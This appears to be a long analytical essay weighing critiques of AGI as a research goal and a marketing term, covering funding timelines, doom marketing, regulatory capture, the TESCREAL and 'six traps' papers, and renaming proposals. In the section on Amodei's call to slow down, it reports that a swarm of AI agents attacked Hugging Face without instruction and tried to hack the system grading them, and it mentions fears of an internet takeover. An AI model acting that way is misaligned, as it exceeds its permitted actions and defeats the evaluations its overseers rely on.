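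Merchant's main evidence is a timeline of when OpenAI used the term. The company first put AGI at the centre of its mission in the Charter of April 2018, two months after it announced that Elon Musk was leaving and that it needed more funders. It stressed AGI again in March 2019, when it set up a company that could take investors' money, and in July, in the headline announcing Microsoft's first billion dollars. In May 2024 the actress Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of imitating her voice, one of a run of scandals. The company responded by announcing a safety committee and a new model on its "path to AGI". Two months later it introduced a five-level scale, ending with AI that can do the work of a whole organisation, and planned to show the scale to investors.

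This pattern is suggestive, but a company that is always raising money will mention almost anything close to a funding round. If rounds came every six months, every statement would fall within three months of one. In a large exception to the pattern, OpenAI and Microsoft did not mention AGI when they announced their $10 billion deal in January 2023. The surge of investment that year followed the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had introduced in fairly ordinary commercial language. Talk of AGI probably helped OpenAI survive until it had something to sell, but it is harder to show that such talk caused the boom.

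Merchant doubted that the industry could earn enough to justify its spending. OpenAI's revenue was running at $3.4 billion a year when he wrote and exceeded $20 billion in 2025, so that part of his report is out of date. But sales do not show that customers are getting what they were promised. *Russell's Teapot*, by the economist Storm, cites a 2026 survey of 6,000 firms that use generative AI, across four countries, in which about 80 per cent had seen no measurable effect on employment or productivity over three years.

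Merchant also goes too far when he writes that by 2024 AGI had become "purely a marketing term", disconnected from research. His example is MavenAGI, a customer-support company that OpenAI praised on its website. That is marketing, but Goertzel's conferences were still taking place, and Chollet was running a public competition based on his definition of intelligence.

### Inevitability, costs and expertise

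The AI Now Institute's second claim concerns the argument that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will, which lets any single company say that holding back would achieve nothing. Altman reasoned like this in private in May 2015, when he wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that someone other than Google had better do it first. They had founded OpenAI by the end of the year.

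The companies acting together, or a government regulating them, could slow the race, though Altman may have been right that one company's restraint would change little. The institute complains that under both Biden and Trump, the American government treated the race as if it had a momentum of its own while speeding it up with public investment and executive orders. Officials also had other reasons, including competition with China, so it is hard to tell how much talk of AGI influenced this policy.

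The institute's third claim is that people use AGI to excuse the problems AI causes now. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed concern about AI's energy use. He argued that people were not organised well enough to solve climate change, so the best hope was to build more data centres and let advanced AI solve it. The institute replies that the hardest parts of the problem are political. Whatever an AI recommends, countries still have to cooperate, and somebody still has to pay to rehouse people who lose their homes.

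Like Price's argument about extinction, Schmidt's could justify almost any sacrifice today unless one asks how likely the benefit is and whether a smaller effort would achieve it. However, the institute quotes only one man's remark and does not identify a power station or data centre that officials approved because they expected AGI to repair the damage.

The claim about expertise has the least evidence. If a machine is about to transform every occupation, the people who build it can seem like authorities on every occupation. Nurses then have to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents for a say in whether schools scan their children's faces. The institute cites a paper in *Nature* which reported that an automated laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists soon criticised the paper for systematic errors. Their criticism shows why specialists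 should check such work, but the laboratory had nothing to do with AGI, and the specialists were heard. Records of who sat on the committees that bought AI for hospitals and schools would be better evidence.

### Promises that are hard to check

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) tries to explain why investors, who usually lose patience when a promised technology fails to appear, have been so patient with AGI. Ordinary hype is about a product that people expect soon, and it collapses if the product disappoints them. "Deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so there is little anyone can check now.

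*Deep Hype* lists nine uncertainties that sustain the promise of AGI. Four concern AGI itself: what it means, what people would use it for, when it will come and how it would make money. The others concern its effects on regulation, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. This vagueness helps a company raise money. An investor who backs a new form of insulin will find out whether it works. With AGI, one investor can hope for new medicines, another for automated offices and a third for better weapons. If one of these hopes fails, the company can emphasise another. Such a promise suits venture capital funds, which expect to lose money on most investments and rely on a few enormous successes.

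Belsunces Gonçalves explains well why a vague goal can raise more money than a precise one, but the treatment of dates is weaker. *Deep Hype* argues that forecasts of an early arrival create urgency and forecasts of a late one avoid accountability. Any forecast would fit that theory. Some of the forecasts it quotes are also fairly easy to check. In 2011 Shane Legg gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028, and that date has not yet passed.

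*Deep Hype* also gets the term's history wrong, and the mistake affects its political argument. It credits Goertzel and Pennachin with coining the term in 2007 and treats AGI as the invention of people who want to free technology from democratic control. But Gubrud had used the term ten years earlier, in a paper that called for arms-control treaties.

Will Douglas Heaven, who has reported on AI for more than a decade, compares AGI to a conspiracy theory in his MIT Technology Review essay *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025). He points out that AGI began as a fringe idea, that nobody can debunk it because it has no fixed definition, and that believers keep changing the date of its arrival. He thinks many of them are also looking for hidden truths and a kind of transcendence. He calls a machine that can do everything better than people "a dream, unmoored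 from reality". Jeremy Cohen, an anthropologist of religion, sees "magical thinking" in the popular idea of AGI, according to HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025), which quotes him from Heaven's essay.

The comparison to a conspiracy theory fits AGI's loose definitions and shifting predicted arrival dates, but it fits less well in other respects. A conspiracy theory normally alleges a secret plot that the plotters deny, whereas AI companies announce that they are trying to build AGI and publish their models' scores. The philosopher Shannon Vallor told Heaven that AGI differs from computers and the internet because it doesn't exist, but there was also a time when computers didn't exist.

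Heaven's evidence fits poorly with the argument that the term serves commercial interests. Mind Matters quotes his report that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, led staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!" at meetings. People who chant this among colleagues, with no customers present, probably believe it.

### The 2025 survey of researchers

To support its case that companies had a commercial motive for talking about AGI, the AI Now Institute stressed how many experts doubted that it was close. It cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. In the survey, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and 84 per cent considered the neural networks behind large models insufficient. At the time, executives were saying that AGI might be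 two years away.

The survey records what researchers thought before the advances of 2026. According to TheZvi's *AI #189*, OpenAI published solutions in early October 2026 to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, which its models had found with an average of three hours' computing on each. GPT-6 Astra had already learned ARC Prize's unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need. The institute had also cited scholars who held that language models can only reflect, compress or remix what people have made, but proving theorems nobody had proved before goes beyond that in any ordinary sense of the words.

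The researchers may still have been right about the narrower question they answered. Developers not only enlarged the models of early 2025 but also trained them to reason for longer and to act through software, and Astra reportedly still loses whatever it learns in a session when the session ends. But the survey no longer supports the suggestion that companies were selling something experts knew to be far off. It still shows that executives sounded much more certain than most researchers, and the institute had good reason to ask why.

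### Warnings as advertising

The AI Now Institute argues that people who warn about extinction have helped the industry as much as anyone, because they too describe AI as immensely powerful. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, uses the term "doom marketing" for companies promoting their AI by saying it might kill everyone. A manager who hears that a machine could overpower humanity may conclude that it is capable enough to do the company's accounts. If the company selling it also presents itself as the most careful developer, worried customers have a reason to choose it over its rivals.

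Merchant's best example is from February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text-generating program and let reporters try it but withheld it from the public. *Wired* called it "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". According to Merchant, the announcement attracted more interest than anything OpenAI had done since its founding. A month later, OpenAI announced the new company that could take investors' money.

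The episode shows that a warning can bring publicity, but it is no evidence about sales, because OpenAI was not selling the program. A company can attract customers by saying that its product is powerful and under control, but saying that it may lose control of the product gives them a reason to keep it away from their bank accounts. Merchant does not share the fear of extinction, but he thinks it may strengthen the public movement against AI companies. Warnings that help turn voters against data centres harm those companies' business.

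### Delay and regulatory capture

The AI Now Institute believes that talk of AGI lets governments put off dealing with the systems already in use. It also complains that fear of extinction has reduced the debate to whether AI should go faster or slower, which leaves little room for questions such as who is responsible for a hospital's faulty software. Yet one of its own examples is the American restrictions on exporting advanced chips. The institute objects that they feed an arms race, but they are a form of regulation and reduce American chip companies' sales.

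A related charge is regulatory capture, which happens when rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Rules with fixed costs can have this effect. If a law required every AI developer to pay for a $5 million safety audit each year, the audit would take 0.025 per cent of revenue at a company with $20 billion in revenue, but half at a start-up with $10 million. The large company might support the law because it believes in the audits, because they burden smaller competitors, or for both reasons. Lawmakers can prevent this burden on start-ups by exempting small developers.

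In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called this accusation convenient for people who want AI to develop faster, and concluded from long experience of corporate claims that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". The columnist Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, repeated the charge after Anthropic's shares went on sale. Wilcox notes that Anthropic campaigned for limits on chip exports to China, and that it would benefit from suspicion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying Anthropic.

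Sacks and the AI Now Institute both say that warnings of catastrophe serve AI companies, but the institute wants much stronger regulation of the industry, while Sacks was defending an administration that wanted less.

The companies' lobbying does not follow a single plan. Altman asked the US Senate for regulation in 2023, but in August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's bill on catastrophic risks, telling its sponsor in a letter that such rules should come from the federal government. The bill covered only the largest models, so it would have burdened OpenAI and spared most start-ups, and a company trying to use regulation against small rivals had little to gain from it. OpenAI's opposition is better evidence that it wanted lighter rules for itself and that its public warnings did not commit it to supporting any particular law.

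Anthropic's record is mixed too. A draft bill it had been promoting in Congress leaked in October 2026, and TheZvi, in *AI #191*, describes it as similar to another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. A weak law whose requirements Anthropic already met would be convenient for it, though it may have thought a weaker bill more likely to pass. A month later Amodei set out what he considered the minimum for good legislation. According to TheZvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he opposed a broad federal override of state AI laws. Companies that want as little regulation as possible usually favour such an override, because it would spare them from complying with different rules in every state.

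### How a claim can be both profitable and true

A company's commercial motive can explain why it makes a claim so often, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. For example, a company that sells smoke alarms profits when people fear fires, but fires are still dangerous, and finding out how often houses burn requires checking the fire service's records.

A company's profit motive affects how much weight its warnings deserve. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain danger is real. If the company would warn about it 90 per cent of the time whether or not it was real, because the warning is good for business either way, then the warning should not change that estimate. But if the company would warn 90 per cent of the time when the danger was real and only 30 per cent of the time when it was not, the estimate should rise to 25 per cent (0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27)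 = 0.25). So a profit motive makes a warning weaker evidence, and in the extreme case no evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely.

One way to tell conviction from strategy is to look at what people believed before there was money in AGI. Goertzel was pursuing thinking machines in the 1990s, when the idea damaged a researcher's reputation, and Gubrud had no AI company to promote. The evidence is less clear for the founders of today's companies. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. OpenAI did not yet exist, but Google had bought DeepMind for $500 million a year before, and Altman ran a firm that invested in start-ups. Amodei (2026) points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he was working on the risks of AI by 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic.

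Merchant accepts that many of these people believe what they say, but he thinks this doesn't matter because the warnings work as marketing either way. He also suspects that Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly to hold back Google. Musk had invested in DeepMind and tried to dissuade its founder from selling, and he wrote in a November 2015 email that there was "a lot of value" in having the public root for OpenAI. These facts are equally consistent with rivalry with Google and fear of AI, since someone who thought AI might destroy the world would also want public support and would not want a competitor to control it.

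The commercial-interest argument can hold even if everyone who promotes AGI is sincere. Suppose 100 researchers have honest opinions about the future of AI, and five of them expect it to transform the world within a decade. Investors looking for enormous returns will fund those five, who then hire staff, publish essays and appear before parliaments. Ten years later, most of what the public hears about AI comes from people who expect AGI, though nobody has lied or changed their mind. This would explain why talk of AGI persists, but it would not show whether the five were right.

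### The call for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026, nine days after OpenAI released Astra, the head of its main rival, Anthropic, asked the whole industry to slow down. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," wrote Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One reason was that AI had begun to help build its successors, which had made progress drastically faster since the summer. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software site Hugging Face without being told to, and had tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

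His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democracies would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, presented this as a joint appeal by the two leading companies.

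This warning is easier to check than the promises in *Deep Hype*, since the 12 months end in September 2027. But Amodei wrote that a swarm "could" be capable of such an attack, so a year without one would not prove him wrong.

*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, reports that reactions to the proposal ranged from "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" to demands that companies stop altogether. (An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public.) President Trump rejected a slowdown. China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) took the proposal seriously but observed that Anthropic had promised only to let others watch it, whatever other companies did. Slowing down depended on its competitors and on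 governments.

In *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, Merchant (2026) argued that fear of extinction was displacing Trump's story of national dominance and leaving Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". The second step of Amodei's plan shows how that could happen. If two leading companies each spend $10 billion a year to keep up with each other, an agreement to halve their spending would save each of them $5 billion a year without either falling behind the other. Competition law normally forbids such agreements between rivals, so Amodei wanted a waiver from the American government. He wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A sincere company and a calculating one would both want that, so we can't tell from his support for coordination which kind his company is.

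Costs that a company accepts alone are more informative. Anthropic was about to go public when the essay appeared, and Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported that its banks might lower the share price or postpone the sale. A purely commercial adviser would probably have told Amodei to hold the essay for a few months. Altman said that OpenAI no longer planned to go public in 2026, but OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, less than the $2 trillion in earlier reports, though nobody can say whether the essay caused the difference.

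The second essay, on 30 November, contained a more concrete sacrifice. Anthropic had postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic knows the original date, that it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors, and that its new products came out anyway. It accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement to investors would be a legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent that day, although index funds had to buy them at the same time for unrelated reasons. *Same Song, New Ticker* also repeats Amodei's claim that holding back the Mythos model from February to June 2026 probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months, which would be a substantial sacrifice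 for caution if his estimate is right.

Anthropic also gave up a safeguard, its 2023 promise to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* records that the company was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and dropped it in February 2026, the month it raised money at a valuation of $380 billion. The article does not claim that one caused the other, and since Anthropic's value had been rising for years, any late change of policy would have coincided with a high valuation. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, gave a more revealing explanation when he said that promising to stop alone no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is the reasoning about inevitability that the AI Now Institute criticises, though Kaplan may well have believed it.

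The outside evaluators could eventually provide better evidence than essays. Amodei has promised that they may publish their conclusions and that Anthropic will not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. It would be very hard to call the warnings marketing if the evaluators reported a serious fault in a profitable model and Anthropic withdrew it while OpenAI went on selling a similar one.

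## Two papers that ask researchers to give up the goal

The AI Now Institute objects mainly to how companies use the idea of AGI. Two academic papers go further and ask researchers to stop trying to build it. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, Gebru and Torres argue that the goal descends from eugenics and that nobody could properly test such a machine for safety. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* relies much less on history. Its sixteen authors, three of whom had written *Unsocial Intelligence* the year before, think pursuing AGI makes researchers worse at choosing what to work on.

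### The claimed descent from eugenics

Timnit Gebru, the founder of DAIR, wrote the paper with Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent years in one of the movements it attacks. At an event in 2023, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that the acronym began as a way to save space. Whenever the two mentioned someone like the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they had to list all the overlapping movements he belonged to. TESCREAL stands for seven of them:

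| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds radically |
| Extropianism | An early organised form of transhumanism, prominent in the 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | AI will improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence |
| Cosmism | Humanity's successors should settle space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better (the name of an internet-era community, not the older school of philosophy) |
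| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

Eugenics was the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who had children. California sterilised more than 20,000 people under a law it repealed only in 1979, according to an article from the University of Fribourg. The same article calls the biologist Julian Huxley both an ardent eugenicist and the intellectual father of transhumanism, a word he coined in the 1950s.

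In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) explains how Gebru and Torres connect Huxley to AGI. They divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and worked through breeding, so any change took generations. The second emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to alter people within a single generation. Transhumanists hoped to go beyond improving humanity and create something superior to it, and Gebru and Torres see AGI as the latest version of that hope.

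They also trace personal connections, noting that Ben Goertzel wrote a Cosmist manifesto. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that reading his work had convinced her the link to eugenics was direct. She placed Shane Legg in the same circle and pointed out that Elon Musk and Peter Thiel had helped to fund DeepMind. Gebru and Torres think that, besides a common ancestry, the seven movements share a belief in a coming utopia or apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes that include a preoccupation with IQ, and great influence, thanks to tens of billions of dollars from current and former billionaires.

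### Whether the origin matters

One reply is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true or worth pursuing. Galton also developed correlation and regression, which statisticians use every day. DAIR's own reading list on the subject includes an article on how eugenics shaped statistics, but few people would conclude from that history that medical researchers should stop using regression.

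The reply defeats any argument that AGI must be a bad goal because eugenicists inspired it. But Gebru and Torres ask in their abstract why so many people in AI treat the goal as beyond question, and the reply has less force there. History is the right kind of evidence for that question. If people inherited a goal without examining it, they have a reason to examine it now, though they may still decide to keep it.

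The history is incomplete, however. The philosopher Seth Lazar has called the account highly polemical and complained that it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Earlier cases support his complaint. DARPA wanted general machine intelligence in 1983 so that weapons could cope with surprises. Gubrud named AGI in 1997 while warning against an arms race, though at the Truthdig event Torres credited Goertzel with naming it in 2007. Goertzel's beliefs may well have influenced his own circle, but people with quite different motives wanted the same kind of machine.

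Gebru and Torres also claim that the discriminatory attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread among people building AGI and result in systems that harm marginalised groups. This is a claim about the present, so the objection that origins prove nothing does not answer it. Torres has collected offensive statements by prominent figures and cases in which leading longtermists cited Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and IQ. Such statements show that the attitudes exist but not how common they are, because someone looking for shocking quotations will find them in any large movement. A survey of laboratory staff would be better evidence. Gebru and Torres would also need to show how the attitudes affect products, since COMPAS and the Dutch benefits program treated groups unequally without anyone trying to build AGI.

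### Whether the seven movements belong together

Members of the supposed bundle disagree about whether anyone should build AGI. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan contrasts the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects AGI to kill everyone, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay costs lives. The Future of Life Institute argues for controllable tools instead of AGI. Yet DAIR's web page about the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, lists a $665 million gift to the institute under the heading "TESCREAL donation".

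Gebru and Torres expected this objection. They argue that people who hope for utopia and people who fear apocalypse imagine roughly the same wonderful future, and differ over how likely AGI is to destroy humanity first. Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will largely determine it. Republicans and Democrats likewise share a belief in elections that would strike a medieval peasant more than their disagreements would. But Brennan objects that Torres attributes the assumptions behind a conversation to everyone taking part in it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Gebru said at the event that the last four letters of the acronym need not involve transhumanism, though she thought longtermists seemed very much like transhumanists.

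The movements therefore disagree too much to share a single ideology with a single programme. A "TESCREAList" might fund an AI laboratory or try to close it. But this disagreement doesn't refute the narrower historical claim that people who dreaded AGI have repeatedly started companies to build it, despite disagreeing with the optimists. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly because they feared what Google would do with AGI, and former OpenAI staff who worried about safety founded Anthropic.

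The two sides also argue about how longtermists reason. Torres describes a calculation in which up to 10⁵⁸ people could live in the future, so the 1.3 billion people now in severe poverty hardly count by comparison. By that calculation, a tiny reduction in extinction risk would be worth almost any sacrifice today. Brennan replies that people who worry about AI generally expect it within decades and consider the danger substantial, so they don't need enormous numbers to justify their concern. If Brennan is right, evidence about AI would do more to settle the dispute than moral philosophy.

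### Testing a system that has no defined use

*The TESCREAL Bundle* also makes an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it. A company selling AGI promises a machine for every task and setting, so there is no list of conditions to test. Gebru and Torres conclude in their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". They ask researchers to build systems with a well-defined scope instead.

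A defined scope makes a good test possible. COMPAS had only one job, so ProPublica could check how well the program did it. But courts were using COMPAS before that check, which shows that a defined scope doesn't ensure that anyone tests a product before it is in use.

Supporters of general-purpose systems can reply that testers can evaluate each use separately. A hospital that wants a chatbot to summarise patients' notes can test it on its own notes without testing unrelated abilities. Computers are already treated this way. Regulators examine the software in a pacemaker, but nobody certifies a computer as safe for every program it might run.

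METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a protocol for checking whether a general model has a dangerous capability. The tester first works out how to get the model's best performance on practice tasks, then runs it on separate test tasks of varying difficulty and calculates an overall score. METR recommends precautions based on the score and how fast scores are rising. It also warns of an "elicitation gap", meaning that a model may be able to do more than the tester managed to get out of it.

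This reply works well for a customer with a definite use in mind, but only partly for a developer who releases a model to the public. If a model makes no serious mistake in 3,000 randomly chosen cases of one use, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that its rate of serious mistakes in that use is below 1 in 1,000 (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Reaching the same confidence for each of 500 uses would take 1.5 million cases, and would still not cover uses that customers invent later. The problem is worse with agents, because they choose their own intermediate steps. No list of intended uses would have included the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

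Gebru and Torres are right that nobody can certify a general system as safe for everything, but it doesn't follow that building one is always unsafe. A developer could release it only for tested uses, restrict what it can do without permission, and monitor it for problems after release. These measures reduce the danger by giving the system some of the defined scope that Gebru and Torres say it lacks.

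### Six traps

*Stop treating 'AGI'* appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Margaret Mitchell and their colleagues describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals. They argue that talk of AGI makes each trap worse, but don't claim that AGI created them.

The *illusion of consensus* occurs when people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. News reports and company publicity refer to AGI as though everyone knew what it was, while one researcher quoted in the paper admits that nobody knows exactly what an AGI would look like. Disagreement about a concept is not a problem in itself. Scholars have argued for years about what "privacy" and "fairness" mean, but most of them are aware that they disagree.

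*Supercharging bad science* refers to experiments whose aims are so vague that almost any result can count as success. One team found that its model could link specific objects with their wider visual context and presented this as evidence of "imagination", although nobody had established that the measurement had much to do with what people call imagination. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also complain that researchers search their data until they find something interesting, then report it as if they had set out to test it. Both practices are easier when researchers haven't defined their ultimate goal.

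Researchers *presume value-neutrality* when they treat a choice about what matters as purely technical. Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence, for example, looks like pure mathematics, but it depends on someone deciding that achieving goals should count as intelligence.

A *goal lottery* occurs when luck or incentives, rather than merit, decide which goals people adopt. For example, neural networks revived in the 2010s partly because chips that suited them happened to be available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also include OpenAI's economic definition of AGI, because what earns money is not necessarily what science or society most needs. They include the pursuit of record benchmark scores too, and are sceptical even of Chollet's ARC puzzles, which he designed to encourage new ideas but which became another score for companies to chase.

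*Generality debt* takes its name from technical debt, the extra work that programmers leave for later when they take shortcuts. Researchers who call a system "general" can put off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight things they might mean by the word, including handling many tasks, coping with data unlike the training data, accepting both text and images, and doing something that surprises people. A system can be general in one of these senses but not another. Margaret Mitchell (2024) had been blunter in testimony to the US Senate, calling "general purpose" a myth, or "a way of not being clear".

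The last trap, *normalized exclusion*, is the habit of leaving people out when setting goals. The paper's example is the profit test for AGI that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on. Two companies privately chose a standard for a technology that was supposed to benefit everyone. Companies also exclude specialists when they promise to replace doctors or teachers without asking them what the job involves. Universities are left out too, because they can't afford the computing power that current work on AGI requires.

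The traps are real, and earlier disputes over definitions, benchmarks and contracts provide further examples of most of them. The claim that AGI makes them worse has less support. Many of the paper's examples, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas or the chips that favoured neural networks, have little to do with AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't compare researchers who pursue AGI with those who don't. One could test part of their claim by comparing how often papers that mention AGI, and papers on similar subjects that don't, state in advance what result would count as failure.

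### Replacing a vague goal with a specific one

The paper makes three recommendations. Researchers should state their goals in highly specific language. They should pursue many goals by many routes, which would mean distributing computing power more evenly instead of devoting most of it to AGI. And they should let more people help choose the goals, including users, experts from other fields, the workers who label data, and anyone the results will affect.

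No result could show that a laboratory had failed to build an AGI that will transform health care, because the laboratory could always say that the transformation was still on its way. A specific goal would be to build a program that drafts discharge letters, which list the medicines each patient should take after going home, at three named hospitals. If 2 per cent of doctors' letters contain a serious mistake about medication, the program would have to halve that rate within a year.

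To test it, the hospitals randomly assign 4,000 patients, half to letters drafted by the program and half to letters written by doctors. Pharmacists check all the letters without knowing which ones the program drafted. They should find about 40 serious mistakes in the doctors' letters and no more than 20 in the program's, a difference that chance would seldom produce. The goal also requires the program to do no worse for patients who need an interpreter. That condition is a value judgment, and stating it openly lets patients and staff argue for a different one before the trial begins.

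A team could reach the specific goal with hand-written rules for the forms that those three hospitals use, and learn nothing that would help a fourth hospital, let alone a school. Generality is a vague goal, but it gives researchers a reason to prefer methods that work elsewhere.

### What the models of 2026 change

This is the best argument for keeping a broad goal, and it has become stronger since the paper appeared. One model, GPT-6 Astra, can handle office software, programming, unfamiliar games and mathematical proofs. Researchers who worked only on specific goals might have built a separate program for each task and never discovered how much one model could do. Morris and colleagues add that a shared account of AGI helps researchers state their goals, predictions and risks, and helps policymakers set clear criteria.

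The history of these models only partly supports broad goals, however. Nearly all of them use the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 mainly as a better method of machine translation. Companies that wanted AGI then spent enormous sums on enlarging it. This gives some support to pluralism, since fewer people might have been working on translation if the whole field had been devoted to AGI. But if resources had been divided evenly, ten projects with a tenth of Astra's processors each might not have produced anything like it.

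The models' success partly answers the goal lottery objection, because the pursuit of AGI has had real engineering merit, whatever drew investors to it. The paper's own account of how researchers neglected neural networks for decades is a warning against dismissing an unfashionable goal too early, and AGI was unfashionable when Goertzel and Legg took it up. Success in mathematics also answers some of the worry about bad science, because a computer can check a proof however vague its discoverers' ambitions were. That worry still applies to claims that a model "is AGI", such as Brockman's and Huang's.

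Generality debt, the problem of putting off the question of what "general" means, remains largely unresolved. Companies built useful general models before anyone had settled that question, so postponing it did not prevent progress. But the postponed work included deciding which uses were safe, and customers and outside evaluators now have to do much of it after the models are built. The quarrel over Astra may have weakened the illusion of consensus by making the disagreement about definitions public.

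Greater capability can't resolve the other two traps. Even if a model could do any job well, people would still have to decide which jobs they want it to do, and who should make that decision. Access to computing power has probably become more unequal, although Tufa Labs' win in the ARC contest shows that a small team can still compete on some problems.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues considered the milder remedy of keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better. They could not rule out that this would work, but they rejected it because a single grand goal conflicts with specificity and pluralism, and because the term is now too hyped for careful definitions to fix. If the field must have one overarching goal, they would choose supporting and benefiting human beings. But that is at least as vague as AGI, and OpenAI already says its mission is to benefit all of humanity. The researchers want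 democratic procedures to decide what the phrase means, which would help only if companies agreed to be bound by the result.

### Proposals to replace the term

Goldfeder and three colleagues, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, would keep a single guiding goal but replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI). They define SAI as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. This is close to Chollet's definition, but they reject his use of human beings as the standard.

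Goldfeder and colleagues object to the term "AGI" mainly because they think human intelligence isn't general. They argue that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as walking and recognising objects, and that people mistake this range for generality because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only compared with other humans, and ordinary computers now play far better. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Musk agreed with Hassabis. They consider the brain general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

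Both points can be true, because Hassabis is describing what a brain could do in principle and LeCun's group is describing what one can do in a lifetime. Researchers can't determine from either fact which machine to build.

The case for specialised machines rests partly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which proves that no learning method beats all others across every possible problem. Suppose a program has seen the binary digits 1, 1, 1 and has to guess the next one. If every continuation is equally likely, either guess is correct half the time. The program can do better only by assuming that some patterns are more common than others. In the real world some are, so a machine that exploits them can be good at many tasks. The theorem rules out a machine that is best at every conceivable task, but few people who want AGI are asking for one.

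Goldfeder and colleagues also point to AlphaFold, which succeeded by concentrating on proteins, and argue that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. They expect a general model to match a specialist only if it contains specialised parts, as some large models do. That exception makes their claim hard to refute, because they could describe any successful general model as a collection of specialists. The difference may not matter to a customer, who sees one system that does many things.

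The new term would improve the debate in one respect, by directing attention to learning, one of Astra's reported weaknesses. It would not end the argument over values, because Goldfeder and colleagues limit SAI to tasks that have "utility" and leave the meaning of that word to others. Somebody would still have to decide how much each kind of work matters. Suppose one system learns an office task in one hour and a laboratory task in nine, while another needs four hours for each. If the two tasks count equally, the second system is faster, averaging four hours against five. If office tasks count three times as much, the first is faster, averaging three hours against four.

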